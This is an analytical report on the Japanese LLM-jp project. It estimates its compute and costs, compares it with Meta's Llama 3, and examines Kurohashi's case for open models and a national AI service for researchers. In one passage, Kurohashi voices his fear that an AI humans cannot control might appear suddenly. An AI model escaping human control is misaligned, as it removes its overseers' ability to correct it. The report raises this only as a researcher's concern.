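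Kurohashi's schedules for the mixture-of-experts models suggest even lower efficiency. Training the 235B-A22B on 10 trillion tokens in six months, with 64 nodes of H200s, would need only about 16% of the GPUs' peak throughput, and the schedule for the 30B-A3B would need about 13%. The schedules may allow for stoppages and for these models' extra network traffic.

The same calculation supports the assumption about the 305B model in the first table. If each B200 has the computing power of two H200s, 256 B200s running from July to March could process 11.7 trillion tokens at about 17% of peak, close to the efficiency in the earlier plans. Processing many more tokens in that time would require better efficiency than LLM-jp has planned for so far.

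LLM-jp could have used its added hardware for larger runs. At 23% of peak performance, its share of ABCI in FY2025 could do about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, between four and five times as many as training the dense 33B model took. A company that wanted the largest possible model would have put most of the GPUs into one run, but LLM-jp divided this capacity among many projects. It published 251 models that year, up from 54 the year before, worked on models that handle images, and lent computing time to outside teams.

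### The gap with Meta, and with everyone else

Most leading US companies no longer publish enough to calculate the size of a training run, a problem the *LLM-jp* paper raised in 2024. For GPT-4, Kurohashi cited an estimate of over a trillion parameters, and Oda's slides give two trillion with a question mark. Calculating the size of GPT-4's training run would also require the number of active parameters and the amount of training text.

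Meta has been more open. Its largest Llama 3 model is dense and has 405 billion parameters, and Oda reports that Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The six-operations rule gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 17 times as many as for LLM-jp's 172B and 16 times as many as for the 33B. Meta's model has more than twice as many parameters as the 172B and was trained on seven times as much text, while LLM-jp has so far had to choose between training a large model and training on a lot of text.

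This is a rough calculation from published sizes, and it compares LLM-jp with a model more than two years old. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the same figures for their current models, so the gap with the largest runs of 2026 is uncertain, though it is almost certainly much wider than 16 to 1.

LLM-jp would need more than three years to train even the 2024 model on its FY2025 share of ABCI, running at 23% of peak. At the price on Oda's slide, the run would cost about $190 million, while the latest supplementary budget is ¥4.7 billion, or roughly $30 million. If LLM-jp could raise its efficiency to 40% of peak, the cost would fall to about $110 million, still more than three times that budget.

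## What does Kurohashi say the gap means, and what does he propose?

Kurohashi mainly objects that a few companies control the strongest language models and develop them in secret. He wants publicly funded researchers to build large models together and publish everything. Since 2026 he has also proposed an AI service for all Japanese researchers, which NII thinks would need about 400 GPU nodes.

He has said much less about the size of the gap. In interviews, essays and slides from 2023 to 2026, he gives no figures for US laboratories' GPUs or spending. He came closest in a conversation with the roboticist Tetsuya Ogata in NII Today's *生成AIに挑む* (2023), where he said small projects could not match companies such as Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon in brains or budget. He thought a bigger project would attract more people and perhaps company donations. Because Japan's computing was limited,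 he also hoped to work with groups in Asia and Europe.

In *オープンデータと生成AI*, an essay for a Japanese university computing association, Kurohashi (2025) mentions European budgets of a different order of magnitude from Japan's. That money is for the European Open Science Cloud, a shared system for research data, not for AI computing. Slides by Suginoo, an economy ministry official, compare computing capacity more directly. According to them, developers of leading models had apparently used more than ten times the capacity of an older version of ABCI, which about 3,000 users shared.

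### From "big science" to unhealthy dependence

In May 2024, a month after LLMC opened, Kurohashi presented its plans to an education ministry committee. In his slides, *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成」について* (Kurohashi, 2024), he calls language models "big science", which takes huge machines and many specialists. He argued that a single company could build a model with around 10 billion parameters but would struggle to build one with around 100 billion or to do enough about its safety. He therefore wanted universities and industry to work together on a national project, which would give companies a better starting point for their own products.

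At least one Japanese company, the telecoms group SoftBank, has passed that threshold. It completed a model with 460 billion parameters in FY2024, according to its *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*. SoftBank could spend far more than most companies, though it also had some public help. Its *Message from the Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* puts its investment in one cluster of A100s at about ¥13 billion after subsidies, roughly three times LLMC's first computing budget. Kurohashi's claim holds better for companies with less money.

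In the September 2024 issue of NII Today, Kurohashi was more worried about secrecy than money. He called LLMC's computing budget for its first year sufficient. But US and Chinese companies led the field, many of them working in secret, and he did not want an AI that humans could not control to appear suddenly. His colleague Jun Suzuki feared that only a handful of researchers at the largest companies would get to work on large language models.

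LLM-jp cannot inspect other developers' closed models, so it can do little about this danger directly. It can develop methods for studying models and train people to use them, but it is uncertain whether those methods would work on much larger systems.

In the 2025 essay, Kurohashi traced the secrecy back to cost. In his account, training is so expensive that only a few organisations can afford it, and they work in private, which leads people to worry about safety and copyright. Cost is a better explanation for the small number of organisations than for their secrecy. Meta's Llama models were expensive too, yet Meta published their weights, though not their training data.

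In the interview *AIを受容した先に見える未来* (spring 2025), Kurohashi said that delaying development was not the right answer to AI's risks, although he thought companies seeking profit would find it hard to examine safety fully. He also saw signs that gains from adding parameters and text were levelling off. A year later, he called the progress of the leading closed models remarkable.

By November 2025, Kurohashi acknowledged that Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese company DeepSeek were becoming more open, but still objected that they kept their training data closed. He argued that AI's effect on society was "far too great to be handled by a small number of private organizations".

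In April 2026, Kurohashi told an education ministry working group that complete dependence on closed models was not healthy for scholarship. Free versions have limits, and paid ones are expensive for a whole university. Researchers cannot safely enter confidential data, have little freedom to train the models further, and may be unable to repeat an experiment.

Open-weight models solve many of these problems, but Kurohashi doubted that companies would keep releasing good ones. He pointed to Llama's changing fortunes and the departure of leading researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team in March 2026. But Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba all released new models in August. Researchers can also keep using a model they have already downloaded, so the risk is mainly that they will fall behind.

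Kurohashi's proposals include working with other countries. NII has signed research agreements with institutes in China, South Korea, Brazil and, in July 2026, India. In his July report, Kurohashi says the Indian agreement covers mathematical reasoning and models for science, but he does not mention pooling computing power.

### Do universities need large models?

The best argument for universities training large models is that some problems appear only at scale. Suzuki cited loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error during training. They become more frequent as models grow, and a bad one can force the engineers to start again. Researchers do not fully understand what causes them, and those who train only small models may never see one.

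Not every expensive failure is of this kind. The wrong optimizer setting behind LLM-jp's failed 172B run affected its smaller models too.

In 2023 Kurohashi gave journalists another reason to build large models. He said that as developers made models ten or a hundred times larger, performance on many tasks rose sharply at some point, and that a good share of those tasks had reached that point by 175 billion parameters. This was a reasonable case for building a model the size of GPT-3, but it is weaker now that LLM-jp's own 8B model, trained on much more text, has scored above GPT-4o on a Japanese conversation test.

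Much of LLM-jp's research on how models work uses small models. The study of how models link Japanese and English used five models with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. Training the largest of these on as much text as the 172B model would take about 2% of the computing used for the 172B. But the larger models in the study held richer information about the two languages and about context, so results from small models may not describe large ones well.

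Suzuki has also compared LLMC to a public utility that raises the general standard of Japanese work on language models. He said the centre is not trying to build the world's best model. Raising the general standard requires some large training runs and full publication of the results, but not matching the spending of OpenAI or Google.

Another option is to make training more efficient. In a separate project on ABCI, Suzuki's group at Tohoku University found that a model's internal values change abruptly near its last layer, and that this "jump" grows during training. The researchers added a penalty for large jumps, which spread the work more evenly over the layers and improved performance in Llama-type models of several sizes. If the method also works at the scale of LLM-jp's largest models, it would let the project train better models with the same computing power.

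### Did extra computing win the tuning contest?

The top three mathematics teams in NII's 2026 tuning contest had all used ABCI time, which looks like evidence that more computing helps. The contestants tuned LLM-jp-4 8B to answer secondary-school questions in Japanese. The contest had an open and a closed track, and NII lent ABCI time only to open-track teams that asked for it. In its report to ABCI, NII concluded that lending the time was effective. The winner scored 92.3%, well ahead of the next two scores, 84.7% and 82.9%.

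This ranking seems to cover only the open track. TohokuNLP reports in *Awarded 1st place in the Open Division* (2026) that its team won that track but came second overall, so a team in the closed track, without ABCI time from NII, apparently did better.

The evidence is weaker still because the teams that asked for computing may have been stronger to begin with. The twelve-member TohokuNLP team, for example, included Suzuki. Yamasaka and Hashimoto (2026) write in *ヒント・手順・Python コード生成、実行による多段パイプラインを用いた数学回答能力の向上* that they entered to get experience with large-scale computing, because their own and rented GPUs were not enough.

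The winning method also depended on good data. The top team collected varied problems, filtered them carefully and used distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers. Another team trained on ABCI but scored close to zero because its model often left out the tags that marked the final answer.

NII could test the effect properly by using a lottery to decide which of the teams that ask for computing time get it. For now, the contest suggests that skilled teams can make good use of ABCI time, but it doesn't show how much of their success is due to it.

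### Is a Japanese model worth the money?

Kurohashi's April 2026 slides include comments from outside users. Most are positive, but one argues that companies will not use a model just because it is Japanese, and that it has to be better than existing open models. An engineer at the company GMO Connect got faulty output from LLM-jp-4 in two common programs for running models. After correcting the settings, the engineer got about the same accuracy as with OpenAI's gpt-oss.

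These critics question the models' usefulness, not public funding as such. The harder question for LLM-jp is why Japan should train models from scratch when it can adapt foreign ones. A group at the Institute of Science Tokyo builds its Swallow models by further training the foreign models Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Naoaki Okazaki, who also works with LLMC, leads the group.

According to Okazaki's report to ABCI, the additional training for the gpt-oss versions used 400 billion tokens. The larger version has about 5.1 billion active parameters, so by the six-operations rule its additional training took about 1.2 × 10²² operations. That is half the number used to train LLM-jp's first 13B model and about 0.5% of the number used for the dense 33B.

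A company that wants a good Japanese assistant is therefore probably better off adapting a foreign model. This doesn't help a researcher who needs a fully open model, and it depends on developers continuing to release open-weight models, which Kurohashi worries they may not do.

### An AI service for 1.4 million people

Kurohashi's most detailed proposal is about helping researchers use models, since few have the GPUs and skills to run one themselves. In 2023 Saku Sugawara of NII said that even running the largest free models took a server costing about ¥10 million, a serious obstacle for students and young researchers. NII is considering a shared service that would offer several leading open models to researchers in every field, including the humanities.

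In April 2026 Kurohashi estimated how many nodes, each with eight H200s, the service would need. He left out large facilities and projects, which he expected to use their own machines, and based the calculation on LLM-jp-4 8B.

| Use | Assumed demand | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Making papers and notes searchable | 800,000 people, 2,000 documents each a year | 12.3 |
| Preparing research data for AI | 5,000 groups, 100 half-hour jobs each a year on one GPU | 3.6 |
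| Training specialised models | 1,000 groups, 12 one-day jobs each a year on one node | 32.9 |
| Analysing research data | 5,000 groups, 20 two-hour jobs each a year on one node | 22.8 |
| Answering questions interactively | 1.43 million people, every day | 127.8 |
| Total | | 199.4 |

The first four rows are simple to calculate. For specialised models, 1,000 groups each running 12 one-day jobs a year need 12,000 node-days, or 32.9 nodes over 365 days. Each job would train the model on about 4 billion tokens. Doing that in a day would require about 30% of a node's peak speed, which is plausible.

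Interactive use makes up almost two thirds of the total. Kurohashi assumed that 500,000 researchers and support staff would send 30 requests a day each, 280,000 graduate students 20, and 650,000 final-year undergraduates 10. That makes 27.1 million requests a day, about one in seven with a PDF attached.

The total of 199.4 nodes is a yearly average, but people ask more questions at some times of day than at others. To keep waiting times reasonable, Kurohashi at least doubled the number, to about 400. This is more than half of ABCI and five times the 80 nodes LLM-jp has there now.

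### Which assumptions matter most?

The estimate depends most on how much people use the service and how fast the model answers. NII measured about 30,000 tokens a second with gpt-oss-120b on an ABCI node while a power limit held the node to two thirds of its normal performance. Kurohashi used 42,000 for a node without the limit and assumed that LLM-jp-4 8B would be equally fast. But the 8B uses 8.6 billion parameters for each token, compared with 5.1 billion for gpt-oss-120b, so it may well be slower.

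The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the other four uses unchanged. The last two rows are based on the rough assumption that speed falls in proportion to active parameters.

| Assumption | Average nodes | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Kurohashi's estimate | 199 | 399 |
| Half as many interactive requests | 136 | 271 |
| Twice as many interactive requests | 327 | 654 |
| Measured speed, with the power limit | 251 | 501 |
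| Slower LLM-jp-4 8B | 287 | 574 |
| LLM-jp's 305B-A29B for interactive use | 798 | 1,597 |

The length of the requests matters just as much, but the slides do not give it. Working backwards from the 127.8 nodes gives a capacity equivalent to about 17,000 tokens of input per request. Kurohashi assumed that writing a token takes six times as long as reading one, so an answer could be at most about 2,900 tokens long, even if the model had no input to read. A model that reasons at length can easily write more than that. Kurohashi also expects AI agents to use the service, and an agent can send many requests for a single task.

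Demand could also be much lower than estimated. The estimate is based on every final-year undergraduate in Japan using the service ten times a day, but many would probably prefer a stronger commercial model. A larger model might keep more of them, but the 305B model could need twice as many nodes as ABCI has.

However, doubling the whole total may be too cautious, because only the interactive users need quick answers. If NII doubled their share to about 256 nodes, roughly half of that capacity would be idle on average. The other four uses need only about 72 nodes, and many of their jobs could run at night. In principle, about 256 nodes could handle everything, though a real service would need some spare capacity for faults and busy periods.

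### Buying or renting 400 nodes

Kurohashi put the cost at about ¥10.5 billion a year if the nodes were publicly owned, and ¥14 billion if NII rented them from commercial clouds. The lower figure comes from an estimate by mdx of ¥30 billion to build the system, spread over five years, plus ¥4.5 billion a year to run it. The higher one is based on LLMC's experience of renting GPUs.

Owning the nodes would save ¥17.5 billion over five years compared with renting, but it would take a little more than three years to become cheaper. Five years is a realistic life for the hardware, since LLM-jp still uses A100s on mdx, which opened in 2021. But by then, newer rented chips might do the same work for much less. Kurohashi also argued that owning the machines would help universities keep the skills to run them and train new specialists.

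Even the cheaper option would cost more than twice the ¥4.7 billion in NII's latest supplementary budget. That option would cost about ¥7,300 a year for each of the 1.43 million users.

The same machines could also train models. At the 23% efficiency implied by Oda's cost estimate, 400 nodes could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, ten times what the dense 33B model needed and almost two thirds of what Meta's largest Llama 3 model needed. If the ministry found the money, NII would have to decide how to divide it between serving researchers and building larger models.

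In July 2026 NII was still studying the service and discussing it with mdx and the university computing centres. One open question is how much users should pay.
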